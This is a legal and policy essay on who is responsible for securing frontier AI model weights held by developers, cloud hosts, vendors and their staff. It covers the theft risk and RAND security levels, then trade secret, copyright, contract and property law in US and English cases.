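# Who must secure frontier model weights: legal ownership, physical custody, and the duties of hosts, employees and contractors

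## Model weights and the people who hold copies of them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude converts text into numbers, combines these with its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. Training begins with more or less random weights and adjusts them over weeks or months until the output is good. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with a usable copy of those files and enough hardware can run the model.

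The weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, are very valuable and usually sit on computers that the company that trained the model (the developer) does not own. Data-centre operators hold copies, as do some customers and contractors, and certain employees at each of these organisations can access them. When a copy gets out, it is often unclear which of these people or organisations had a legal duty to prevent it, to whom they owed that duty, and how much care it required. Much of the law that might settle these questions is older than computers, and judges developed it for objects that only one person can hold at a time.

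### What a thief gets

In a common format, each weight takes two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights fills about two terabytes. To save memory, operators often round each weight to one byte or half a byte, which shrinks the same model to about one terabyte or half a terabyte. Developers of closed models rarely publish their models' sizes. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) put frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow.

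A two-terabyte copy of model weights fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sending it over a ten-gigabit-per-second network connection at full speed takes about 27 minutes. If the developer capped all traffic leaving the storage system at one megabyte per second, the transfer would take 23 days, and someone would have a fair chance of noticing. For this reason, Nevo and colleagues treated the size of the weights as a help to the defender and included hardware-enforced limits on output speed in their stricter recommendations.

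A thief avoids nearly all of the cost of making the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, figures that later models have long since exceeded. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only two other things, the model's architecture (the plan by which its parts fit together) and computing power. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND estimated the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Just holding the two-terabyte model in memory would take 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which cloud companies rent by the hour.

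A developer's safeguards do not reliably constrain someone who steals the weights. Some safeguards are part of what the model learned, such as its tendency to refuse certain requests, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary with the weights could remove these and redistribute the unconstrained version at scale. Others, such as monitoring and closing abusive accounts, depend on the developer's servers and do not apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere.

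Someone who steals model weights normally copies them, leaving the originals in place and the model still serving customers, so the developer may learn of the theft late or never. The developer has lost exclusive control of the model. That is a real loss, but it is hard to fit under legal rules that depend on what the thief took away.

A developer cannot effectively recover stolen weights. A court can order the thief to hand over a drive, but the thief can copy it first. Each copy works as well as the original without any connection to the developer, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. The main exception is an encrypted copy, which is useless to anyone who never gets the key. By contrast, if a customer only has an account, the developer can close it in seconds.

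Nevo and colleagues (2024) counted one leak of a model that was near the frontier at the time, or two on a looser reading, and considered the damage irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. These findings seem compatible if a leak that starts with someone who had permission to hold the files is not theft. Whether such a leak is theft is partly a legal question.

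Weights are a more definite thing to protect than a developer's other secrets, because one can ask where each copy is and who controls it. Training methods and design know-how are spread across code, documents and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can give some of these secrets away.

### Where the copies sit

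Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running at once, and the developer typically rents them. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* states that the company trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. It also lists agreements for capacity with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, with Microsoft and Nvidia, and with the data-centre firm Fluidstack. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing for its share offering contains $895.4 billion of computing commitments.

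Even the hardware can have several owners. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the newsletter writer capefearadvisors pieced together Anthropic's arrangements from other companies' filings and found a twenty-year lease at a Kentucky campus and a separate financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. So a landlord may own the building and a lender's vehicle the chips, while a third company employs the people who run the site. That third company matters most for security, because the vehicle that owns the chips may have no login and no staff on site.

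The developer's engineers log in to the machines they rent. Administrators at the host (the company that runs the data centre or cloud service) control the software that starts, stops and repairs those machines, and the host's technicians and repair contractors have physical access to them. During training, people without the storage encryption keys may still be able to read the weights, because the chips have to calculate with unencrypted numbers, which are readable in memory unless the hardware supports encryption in use.

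A training run saves full copies of the weights at intervals so that a crash does not waste months of work, and a long run can leave many copies in storage. The host owns the disks, and the developer decides which accounts may read them. Several teams may need access. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* describes firms in which the research team keeps the weights in its own cloud account and a separate hosting team must reach them from another account to put the model into service. The weights can also be encrypted. Under the procedure in AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to copy models*, a customer attaches a policy to the encryption key that sets who may decrypt the model, and Amazon's machines apply it. This should stop a technician who steals a disk from reading the weights, but it protects much less against one who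 gets into an account that the policy allows.

Some copies are kept outside data centres. In the talk *Security*, a speaker at the research organisation FAR.AI said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected developers to scale this back. On a laptop, one employee can log in, physically access the machine and probably unlock the disk.

When the developer puts the model into service, the number of copies grows, because every group of chips that answers users needs the full weights in memory. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to give Anthropic the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. If each copy of a model took up a hundred chips, a site of that size could hold 2,200 copies at once. Control is divided as it is in training. The host owns or leases the machines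 and its staff have physical access to them, while the developer logs in remotely and sets the rules for the stored keys.

But this host is also a competitor, because SpaceX owns xAI, which trains its own models. Axios reported that xAI would keep to a separate site, Colossus 2, but the passage of SpaceX's share prospectus quoted in Willison (2026) describes agreements with Anthropic for capacity at both sites. A developer therefore cannot assume that its host has no use for the weights, though none of this is evidence that SpaceX has looked at anyone's weights.

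Control shifts further from the developer when a cloud partner runs the model service, as Amazon does with Bedrock, which offers many companies' models to Amazon's own customers. The partner owns or leases the machines, employs the technicians and operates the service. It may also hold the working keys, and its engineers may be the only people who can log in to the servers that hold the weights, which would shut out even the developer. Customers never need the weights file. According to AWS's *model access*, a customer's account needs permission to subscribe to a model, and then it sends text and gets text back. A model that a customer has adapted is initially confined to one account and one region. AWS's *Share a model for another account to use* explains that the recipient of a shared model makes a copy, so even an orderly handover within one cloud increases the number of copies.

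Some customers, such as a defence ministry, will not send their text to anyone else's computers, so the model has to run on their own. RAND's report lists this "on-premises" arrangement, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently, as one of the five main settings in which developers have to protect weights; the others are training, research, internal use and public service over the internet. If the customer's network has no outside connection, the developer cannot monitor activity on it or switch the model off. The customer owns the machines, its administrators log in to them, and its guards decide who enters the room, though the equipment's maker may still send people to repair it. The developer can keep some control only if it supplied the weights in a form that cannot be used without a key it has withheld.

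By contrast, an outside tester, such as a security firm that looks for dangerous abilities before release, usually has no copy of the weights. It logs in remotely, perhaps to a version of the model with fewer safeguards, while the developer and its host keep the machines and keys. Some work, such as studying the model's internals or retraining it, requires the weights themselves, so the developer must either let the tester work on the developer's systems or send a copy. If it sends a copy, the tester's staff can log in, physically reach the machine and use the key, which puts the testing firm in much the same position, for security purposes, as the customer with the isolated network.

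A developer can keep a model's weights out of several of these places by using the model only internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that such a model would be no easier for outsiders to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. The risk of theft by insiders remains.

### Four relations to a copy

The law distinguishes between owning a copy, possessing it, having custody of it and having access to it, and attaches different duties to each. For example, when a collector stores a painting in a warehouse, the collector owns it, and the warehouse company possesses it because the company controls it and intends to keep others away. A porter who carries the painting has only custody, because the porter's employer keeps legal possession. A scholar who views it by appointment has access.

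| Relation | What it consists of | Who might stand in it to a copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Owning | Having the legal rights in the weights | The developer |
| Possessing | Controlling a copy and intending to exclude others | A customer with a copy on its own machines; arguably a host |
| Having bare custody | Handling a copy for an employer who keeps possession | A host's technician; a developer's engineer |
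| Having access | Using the model or a computer remotely, with or without a copy in reach | A customer of a model service; most outside testers |

A custodian is anyone who physically controls a copy that belongs to someone else, whatever the law ends up calling that control. The broad term is useful because it is unclear whether a person can possess, or even own, a file. Weights also differ from the painting in that a technician who copies the file has the model itself, while the porter who photographs the painting has only a photograph.

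### Which attackers a custodian might have to resist

A duty to protect weights means little unless it is clear which attackers they must be protected from. The field still uses the terms set out in RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 most professionals looking for an easy target, and Level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which the top cyber powers can run more than a hundred times a year. Level 5 should stop most of the handful of operations to which those states give top priority. In 2024 RAND considered Level 5 unachievable.

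The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is probably the important one for custodians. Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A host could therefore meet every Level 2 measure and still have no protection against a dishonest technician on its own staff. Level 3 also calls for guarded data centres and frequent sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices, which a developer that rents its machines cannot carry out itself. Yet RAND addressed its measures to AI organisations, and its levels describe how secure a system is without dividing the work between a developer and its host.

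RAND's security levels have never had the force of law, and RAND did not present them as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts agreed much less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with authorised access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Developers and policy groups have nevertheless taken up the levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that bases its planned security on RAND's recommendations, though only "if and when" its models show certain dangerous skills. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes work on a standard for the top level, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it. According to the *International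 AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to resisting criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment.

### A standing example

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model and stores its two terabytes of weights with a host under an ordinary cloud contract. One of the host's technicians has a maintenance login that happens to give access to the files in readable form. The technician's job is to keep the machines running, and it includes no permission to open or copy customers' data. The technician copies the weights to a portable drive and takes it home. The developer's copy is untouched, and neither company notices for months.

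The developer has also sent a copy to a vendor, a small firm it hired to adapt the model for a customer. One of the vendor's employees has full permission to open and work on the files. Some months after the technician's night shift, this employee posts the files on a public website, and strangers download them before the site takes them down.

One important difference between the two cases is that the vendor's employee was supposed to be using the contents of the files, whereas the technician had no business with them. Another is that the vendor knew it had a frontier model, while the host knew it was storing a customer's data but perhaps not that the data included such a model. The order of events also matters because securing particular copies has no value once the weights are public, as RAND observes of models that developers release on purpose. If somebody later does harm with the model,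 it may be impossible to tell whether the technician's copy or the vendor's was the source.

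## What it means to own model weights

A developer that claims to own a model's weights relies mostly on trade secret law, backed by contracts and perhaps copyright. Unlike ownership of a painting, each of these gives the developer claims only against certain people who do certain things with the weights, though someone who escapes one kind of claim may still face another. Whether anyone can own the file itself is a separate, harder question.

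### The weights as a trade secret

Section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code defines a trade secret as scientific, technical or business information of almost any kind, stored in any form, that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret". The information must also have economic value because outsiders who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The states have their own statutes, most of them based on a model law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Sharon Sandeen's *Lost in the Cloud* (2014) counted forty-seven states that had adopted it in substance.

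Weights easily meet the value requirement for a trade secret, given how much a thief saves by taking them. The Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden writes in a post, *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, that frontier weights "comfortably" satisfy the whole definition of a trade secret.

The owner can sue anyone who misappropriates the secret. Under the federal statute, misappropriation includes acquiring the secret with reason to know that it was obtained by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. It also includes disclosing or using the secret without consent, for example after receiving it under a duty of secrecy. So the technician who copied the weights to a portable drive probably misappropriated them by that act alone. The vendor's employee acquired them properly and misappropriated them only by posting them. Strangers who downloaded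 the files are liable only if they knew or had reason to know that the files were someone's stolen or leaked secret, which might not be hard to show if the post named the model.

A court can order the wrongdoer to stop, and can award the developer its losses plus any of the wrongdoer's profits not already counted in those losses. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that sum. The developer has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft, or should have with reasonable diligence. The statute also applies to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if part of the act took place in the United States. Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime.

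The right does not bar reverse engineering or independent discovery, so a company that arrives at similar weights through its own training owes the original developer nothing. Beck Reed Riden treats distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers, as an unsettled case. The distiller never accesses the weights, but may break the developer's terms of service and collect answers on a scale that no human user could.

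The statute defines "owner" more broadly than everyday usage does, as whoever holds "rightful legal or equitable title to, or license in," the secret. A defence ministry with a licensed copy of a model on its own machines is therefore an owner, and a vendor licensed to adapt the model may be one too. The U.S. Code gives the federal right to sue to "an owner", so several companies may hold that right for the same weights.

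### Security as a condition of the right

Information that a company leaves unprotected may not qualify as a trade secret, because the definition requires reasonable measures to keep it secret. Ownership of physical goods doesn't depend on such measures, so a company still owns what it leaves in an unlocked warehouse. Sandeen attributes the requirement for trade secrets to the lack of a public register. Employees and business partners can learn from an owner's precautions that the information is secret and that they could be liable for misusing it. The requirement also stops companies from later claiming secrecy for information they wish they had protected.

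How much security is reasonable depends on the circumstances, and Sandeen found nothing in the uniform act or the cases to show whether the line lies nearer to no effort or to extreme effort. For weights that cost billions to make, a court might well expect more than passwords. RAND's security levels are an obvious reference for an expert witness, although a developer could probably fall short of the higher ones and still have a valid trade secret. What counts as reasonable may also change. Gershenson and Pope (2026) suggest in *Trade Secrets 2026* that AI, by making more information readily ascertainable, could push owners into an arms race of protective measures.

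A developer that fails this condition because of poor security loses its own claim against the thief, but the condition creates no duty to anyone else.

Courts seem to care at least as much about confidentiality agreements as about physical security. Turret Labs made a program for scheduling air cargo and let its licensee, Lufthansa Cargo Americas, decide who could log in. Turret alleged that a competitor gained access by posing as a freight forwarder and then copied the program. In *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of Turret's trade secret claim because Turret had not alleged that Lufthansa or the program's users had to keep anything confidential. Turret kept its servers in monitored cages, but the judges called these "largely irrelevant" because Lufthansa could let people in to see how the program worked. The trial court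 had said that Turret "delegated total control over the sharing" of its program, according to Mondaq's *Preserving Trade Secrets by Taking Additional Protective Measures in Your Licensing Agreement*.

The appeal ruling has no precedential effect, and its facts differ considerably from weight theft. Every user could see what Turret's program did, whereas the customer of a model service never sees the weights. Turret's users are more comparable to the vendor, which received a complete copy of the weights. If the developer sent that copy without a confidentiality agreement, the guards at its own data centre would not help it much in court. The Second Circuit contrasted Turret's position with an earlier case in which the owner had encrypted its source code and made licensees promise confidentiality, measures the Ninth Circuit accepted as reasonable.

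An owner can also lose a trade secret claim by putting the secret into someone else's service without protecting it. The business group EACCNY describes a January 2026 decision against Rebecca Trinidad, who accused OpenAI of taking AI frameworks that she had developed in conversations with ChatGPT. The court dismissed the federal claim because she had not alleged any reasonable measures to keep the frameworks secret. Trinidad had no lawyer, so the case is not a strong guide to what a well-advised company could argue.

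### Whether a careless host can cost the developer its secret

Sandeen argued that an owner could lose the legal right to a secret just by storing it with a cloud company. An owner who voluntarily discloses a secret to someone with no duty of confidentiality risks losing that right, even if the recipient tells nobody. The duty must come from an agreement or from a relationship to which the law attaches it, such as that of lawyer and client; holding the secret is not enough. Sandeen found no decision that treated cloud storage as such a relationship. The standard cloud terms of the time often disclaimed responsibility for security, which made it hard to argue that the host had implicitly promised confidentiality.

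To avoid this result, Sandeen proposed that courts distinguish "disclosures" from "mere transfers". If the host cannot open the data, or can but does not, or opens it only for a limited purpose without using it, the owner has merely transferred it and keeps its trade secret rights. If the host opens and uses the data, the owner has disclosed it and keeps those rights only if the host owes a duty of confidentiality. Encrypted weights in storage are an easy case under this test. A cloud partner that loads the weights and sells the model's answers is a harder case, because it is using the weights even if no one at the company looks at them.

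This was a proposal for reform, and a developer doesn't need to rely on it if the host promises confidentiality in writing. Sandeen was mostly concerned with standard terms that small customers accept without reading. A developer that spends billions with a host should be able to negotiate its terms.

If the host makes that promise and is careless anyway, its lapse should not by itself count against a developer that chose and supervised it sensibly, because the federal definition concerns the owner's conduct. A leak is the greater danger. Information that becomes generally known is no longer secret, whoever was at fault, and Sandeen points out that an owner can lose the right instantly without having done anything wrong. The technician's copy probably does not have this effect while it stays in a drawer, but the public posting by the vendor's employee probably does. The developer could still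 sue the employee for its loss, but it might have no claim left against people who pick up the files a year later. A careless custodian with no right of its own in the weights can therefore destroy the owner's right.

### The doubt over copyright

Copyright would help after a leak because it does not depend on secrecy. The copyright owner can enforce it against anyone who copies the work, including people who found the files on a public site and thought they were free to use.

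But American copyright requires a human author. An article on the legal site Mondaq cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals decision confirming that copyright does not protect works generated solely by AI. It adds that copyright does not cover functional aspects of AI systems, such as a model's architecture or training methods. Both limits are problems for weights, because no person chooses their values, which an automatic procedure adjusts billions at a time, and because they are valuable for what they do rather than what they express.

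The developer's best argument for authorship is that its engineers chose the data, the architecture and the training goal, much as a photographer chooses the scene that the camera records. This argument is weaker than it sounds because most of those choices concern method, which copyright does not protect. Still, *Thaler* does not settle the question, because the applicant there named the machine as the sole author, which no developer would do. American courts appear not to have ruled on copyright in weights. English law is more generous about authorship. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the necessary arrangements for it. The developer would still have to persuade a court that a file of numbers is an original literary work.

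Two European decisions of November 2025 addressed the legal nature of a trained model by asking whether it contains other people's works. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court accepted that an intangible thing could be an infringing copy, but held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not one, because its weights did not store the photographs used in training. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this issue. A week after the English ruling, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics, and that this was reproduction under copyright law. That judgment was also open to appeal.

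The two rulings concern different models and different evidence, so both could be right on their facts. An experiment that Beck Reed Riden describes supports the Munich court's view of language models. Researchers further trained three commercial models to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of copyrighted books that were not in the additional training, so the books must already have been in the weights. One model, further trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels, reproduced long stretches of other authors' work. Similar training on synthetic text did not have this effect.

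Neither court decided who owns a model's weights. But if the Munich view prevails, authors and songwriters will have claims over a file that the developer calls its own, and a host that stores the file in Germany might be making infringing copies of their works.

### What a contract adds

Of the three bases, only contract lets a developer demand a particular standard of care in advance. It can require encryption, background checks, prompt notice of a security breach, and deletion of the weights when the work is done. Orrick's *If Trade Secrets Misappropriation Claims Can Be Brought by Non-Owners* (2020) advises owners to reserve a right to audit how their licensees protect secrets, and to require notice when an employee with access leaves. The developer can sue if these terms are broken, whether or not the weights still qualify as a trade secret.

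Contracts are especially important in states that follow the uniform act because, as Sandeen explains, the act displaces most other civil claims for the misuse of a secret but not contract claims. A developer that neglected its contract may therefore find it hard to bring a general claim for breach of confidence instead.

A contract binds only its parties. The host's technician has an employment contract with the host but probably none with the developer, and strangers who download the posted files have no contract with either. The contract should also settle who owns an adapted version of the model. If the vendor retrains the weights for a customer, the developer, the vendor and the customer may each believe they own the new weights.

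### When someone other than the owner can sue

Under some state laws, a company can sue over a trade secret without owning it. The leading decision came from the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court. DTM Research demonstrated a data-mining method to AT&T under confidentiality agreements and asked $24 million for it. AT&T declined, and DTM sued, alleging that AT&T had kept and used the method. AT&T replied that DTM did not own the method because it had taken parts of it from the US government. In *DTM Research, L.L.C. v. AT&T Corporation*, Judge Niemeyer (2001) held that under Maryland law DTM did not have to prove full ownership to bring its claim. He reasoned that a trade secret's value comes from its secrecy, so a person "owns" one by knowing it while it remains secret.

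This could matter to a developer whose training data included pirated books. A thief might argue that the developer had no clean title to the weights, but after *DTM* that argument would probably fail in Maryland. The federal definition refers to "rightful" title, which gives the thief slightly more basis for the argument.

In 2020 the Third Circuit reached a similar result under Pennsylvania law in *Advanced Fluid Systems v. Huber*. Advanced Fluid Systems had built a hydraulic system for a rocket launch site under a contract that made its drawings the property of the site's operator, a Virginia state authority. Kevin Huber, one of the company's engineers, passed confidential drawings to a competitor and then won the follow-on work with his own firm. Crowell & Moring's *A Story of Disloyalty and Deception* (2020) reports that the court upheld a $3.5 million award and held that lawful possession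 of a trade secret was enough to sue for misappropriation. The court reasoned that a strict ownership rule would ignore the substantial interest a lawful possessor can have in keeping the information secret. Fenwick & West's *Can a Non-Owner of a Trade Secret Sue for Misappropriation?* lists the Tenth Circuit as taking the same position.

Who can sue over a trade secret varies by jurisdiction. Orrick notes that only an owner can sue in Louisiana, and the same is true under the federal statute, which defines "owner" more broadly. Orrick's *Trade Secret Ownership* (2020) says that courts in other uniform-act states may follow *Huber*, but presumably not in federal claims. In the EU and the UK, the trade secret "holder" can sue, and the legislation defines a holder as anyone lawfully controlling the secret.

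A cloud host could try to use these rules if, for example, its technician stole a customer's weights. It would first have to show that it possessed the weights. Even then, its case would be weaker than that of the company in *Huber*, which had made the drawings and relied on them in its business. A host that only stores encrypted files does not know the secret, and has little interest in its value beyond protecting its reputation and avoiding lawsuits. A cloud partner that sells access to the model has a much better case, because secrecy protects its revenue. If that partner has a licence to run the model, it may count as an owner under the federal statute, in which case it would not need to rely on *Huber*.

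A storage host might argue that it is a licensee too. Sandeen quotes Google's 2014 terms, which gave the company a licence to "use, host, store, reproduce" whatever customers uploaded. But permission to copy a file to run the service is probably not a licence in the secret the file contains. A careful developer would settle this in the contract, and Orrick suggests requiring licensees to coordinate with the owner before they sue anyone.

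The right to sue a thief, whether it belongs to the developer or to a lawful possessor, does not oblige anyone to prevent the theft. In the technician's case, the developer is plainly the wronged party and can sue the technician, who is unlikely to have the money to pay for a frontier model. The host has money, but it did not take the weights by improper means, since the developer handed them over, and it has not itself used or disclosed them. Unless a court attributes the technician's act to the host, the host's failure to stop it is not misappropriation. Any claim that the host should have guarded the weights better has to rest on its contract, or on a duty that comes with holding someone else's property.

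## Whether a file can be possessed

Some duties come from holding another person's property, even without a promise to look after it, and they mostly depend on possession. Bailment begins when someone knowingly takes possession of another's goods, and the holder must then take care of them. Conversion is the wrong of dealing with goods in a way that denies the owner's rights, such as by stealing, selling or destroying the goods. A person suing for conversion usually has to show that they possessed the goods or had a right to possess them. A lien lets someone who has worked on goods keep them until the owner pays. The law firm Olswang's *Tangible vs intangible* gives the examples of the dry cleaner and the car mechanic.

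If a host possesses the weights on its disks, the developer may have a claim for carelessness that does not depend on the contract, but the host may also be entitled to withhold the weights until the developer pays its bill. If nobody can possess a file, neither company has these rights. A person can certainly possess a disk, but the developer usually rents the disks and wants the file protected.

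### Why files fit possession badly

*Capturing Intangibles in a Property Restatement* (Newman and Smith, 2024) traces possession to two facts about physical things: a person usually has to be in a certain position relative to a thing to use it, such as holding it, and only a few people can be in that position at once. Someone who controls a hammer well enough to use it therefore normally excludes everyone else. Under the law, possession can continue after physical control ends. A driver who leaves a car at an airport and flies to Australia still possesses it, because passers-by can tell that it is somebody's and know to leave it alone.

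A person can use data without being able to exclude others from it. Newman and Smith, two American law professors who are helping to draft a new restatement of property law, distinguish a file, meaning the information itself, from an "instance", meaning a physical copy of it. A person who can open one copy can use the information fully, however many other copies exist. Someone who comes across a copy cannot tell whether it is a spare or the last one. Newman and Smith therefore argue that the holder of a copy cannot be presumed responsible for the value of the file in the way that a warehouse is for the value of a painting it stores.

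This argument is only partly true of weights. A host can do nothing about copies held elsewhere, but a leak of its own copy is enough to end the weights' secrecy. Newman and Smith leave the protection of secrecy to intellectual property and privacy law. They point out that if possession meant exclusive control of a file, every unauthorised copy would be a wrong against property, whatever limits copyright law sets. A developer with no clear copyright in its weights would then get much the same protection from property law.

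### The English position

English law traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, which are physical objects, and things in action, which are rights that a person can enforce only by suing, such as debts. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal had to apply this division to a database. Datateam, a magazine publisher, had hired Your Response to manage its subscriber database. After a dispute over fees, Your Response refused to give Datateam access to the database until Datateam paid.

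Your Response said that it possessed the database and so had a lien over it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Information held in electronic databases not property which can be possessed*, the company argued that the database existed in physical form on its servers, that it controlled the data and could keep others out, and that a database was much like a paper document. It also asked the court to recognise intangible property separate from things in action. The judges rejected all four arguments and held that Your Response had broken its contract by refusing to hand over a copy.

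Lord Justice Floyd distinguished between information, the medium that carries it and the legal rights it gives rise to. He said the law treats the medium and the rights as property but has never treated the information that way. Lord Justice Davis was concerned that allowing a lien over data could put an IT supplier ahead of other creditors in an insolvency, and about the effect on the law of theft. The court ruled for the company whose data it was. A frontier developer that falls behind on its bills would benefit from the same rule, unless its contract allows the host to suspend access.

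A third judge, Lord Justice Moore-Bick, saw a "powerful case" for a third category of property. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends reforms to English law, later proposed one, mainly for cryptocurrencies. Its *Digital assets as personal property* (2024) treats rivalrousness as a particularly helpful sign that something can be property. A thing is rivalrous if one person's use of it necessarily prevents others from making equivalent use of it at the same time. Bitcoin is rivalrous because the network's rules stop anyone from spending the same coin twice, but a file on a hard drive is not, as the law firm Wiggin's *Let's make it official* explains.

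The Commission therefore expected digital files to fall outside the third category in most cases, though not necessarily all, and wrote that normal files could not attract property rights "as currently designed". That wording could allow property rights in a file that works on only one machine at a time. A developer might try to do this by tying weights to a key inside particular chips, but then the key or the chip would probably be rivalrous, rather than the weights.

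The Commission also did not want courts to stretch possession to cover the new category. It expected them to develop rules about control, which would probably differ from the existing rules on bailment, liens and conversion. Parliament has extended possession to one kind of electronic record. The Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 allows a person to possess certain trade documents in electronic form if they meet requirements that replicate the properties of paper. Weights are not trade documents, and a file that its holders can freely duplicate would not meet those requirements anyway.

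The UK's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* has been in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 2 December 2025. Under its one operative section, falling outside both traditional categories does not by itself disqualify a thing from being personal property. Under the Commission's 2024 draft, such a thing "is capable of being" property. The final wording removes one objection to treating weights as property but leaves the others in place, including the lack of rivalry. The courts must still decide which things qualify and what rights people have in them.

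In *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor* (2026), the High Court considered whether the Act had changed the law of conversion. A man alleged that his estranged wife had secretly recorded him to learn the 24 words that gave access to his bitcoin, and had then moved coins worth £160 million to £180 million. Both sides accepted that bitcoin is property, but Mr Justice Cotter struck out the claim in conversion because he was bound by *OBG v Allan* (2007), in which the House of Lords, then the highest court, had confined conversion to physical goods.

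Bitcoin is a much better candidate for conversion than weights are, because taking a bitcoin deprives its owner of it. If the English courts will not apply conversion to bitcoin, they are very unlikely to apply it to a file that the owner still has. The husband could still pursue other claims, including restitution and breach of confidence, and the judge did not rule out a new wrong modelled partly on conversion. The judge also quoted *Clerk & Lindsell*, a leading textbook on torts, which suggests that a person who knowingly deals with someone else's intangible property may already be liable, and that this could be significant for computer files.

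The same textbook treats disks and memory sticks as ordinary physical property, so altering or erasing the data on one could be a trespass to the device. It is less definite about someone who only reads or extracts data, which is closer to what a weight thief does. Even if that is a trespass, the right to sue would normally belong to whoever possesses the machine, probably the host, so the developer would gain little.

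### The New York position

New York's highest court reached a different result in *Thyroff v Nationwide* (2007). Thyroff, an insurance agent, kept business records and personal files on a computer system he leased from Nationwide. When Nationwide ended the relationship, it took back the system and he lost access to his data. The court unanimously allowed him to sue for conversion. It saw no reason to treat a computer record differently from one made "by pen on paper or quill on parchment", as quoted in the law firm Seyfarth's *New York Court of Appeals Decision Arms Cybertheft Victims* (2007).

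Another law firm, Simpson Thacher, noted that the court carefully limited its decision to the kind of property in the case, electronic records "indistinguishable from printed documents". A host could argue that weights are nothing like printed documents, because a trillion weights printed at 500 to a page would fill two billion pages, and nobody could use them in that form. This seems a weak reason to protect an agent's customer list and not a frontier model, but it would give a cautious judge a way to distinguish *Thyroff*.

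*Thyroff* was also about losing access, and courts have not extended it to copying. Newman and Smith cite a 2018 federal decision, *Fischkoff v. Iovance*, which held that under New York law a person who copies files without denying the owner access has not converted them. Courts in Arizona and California have likewise refused to treat mere copying as conversion. A New York trial court did find conversion in 2005, where someone had copied a file that existed nowhere else and deleted the original.

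### What scholars propose

Marinotti (2022) argues in *Possessing Intangibles* that someone can possess a thing without physically controlling it. On this view, the purpose of possession is to show others that someone claims the thing, so that the law can fairly hold them liable for interfering with it. A name on a suitcase does this for a physical object, and a login screen might do it for a digital one. Marinotti also warns that without a general concept of possession, lawmakers will write separate rules for each new kind of digital asset, making the law more confused.

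This theory works well for the host's technician, who could hardly have mistaken a customer's restricted files for his own. It works less well once the weights are on a public website, where the person who posts them can remove the developer's name. It also leaves unclear whether a stranger who knows that someone claims a file must avoid copying it or only avoid cutting off the claimant's access.

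Johan David Michels and Christopher Millard, who study cloud computing law at Queen Mary University of London, propose basing title to a digital file on control of it. A New Zealand court took a similar approach in *Henderson v Walker* (2019). It held that a person could possess digital files, and so sue for their conversion, partly because one can exclude others from them. The court reasoned that conversion already protected paper records and that it would be arbitrary for the law to depend on the medium.

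A right to possess a file makes most sense if it applies to a particular copy. Two people can use identical copies at once, but someone who deletes a copy or changes its password stops others from using that one. The main difficulty for weights is that the host controls the machines while the developer controls the accounts, and either can usually shut the other out in some way. A court would need a rule for deciding whose control counts as possession, and the contract might supply it.

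Newman and Smith think that intangibles differ too much for one broad definition of possession. A domain name can have only one registered holder, so someone who falsifies the register takes the name away much as a thief takes a car. For data, they would consider only a small extension of conversion. Under it, a person would be liable for knowingly denying the holder all access to a file, for example by deleting what they know to be the only copy.

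They are cautious partly because the remedy is severe. Conversion does not require fault, and the person liable normally has to pay the full value of the thing. Under the ordinary rule, a student who downloaded leaked weights in good faith could owe the developer the price of a frontier model. Newman and Smith call such liability "unjustifiably draconian" where the holder of a copy may not have affected the owner's access.

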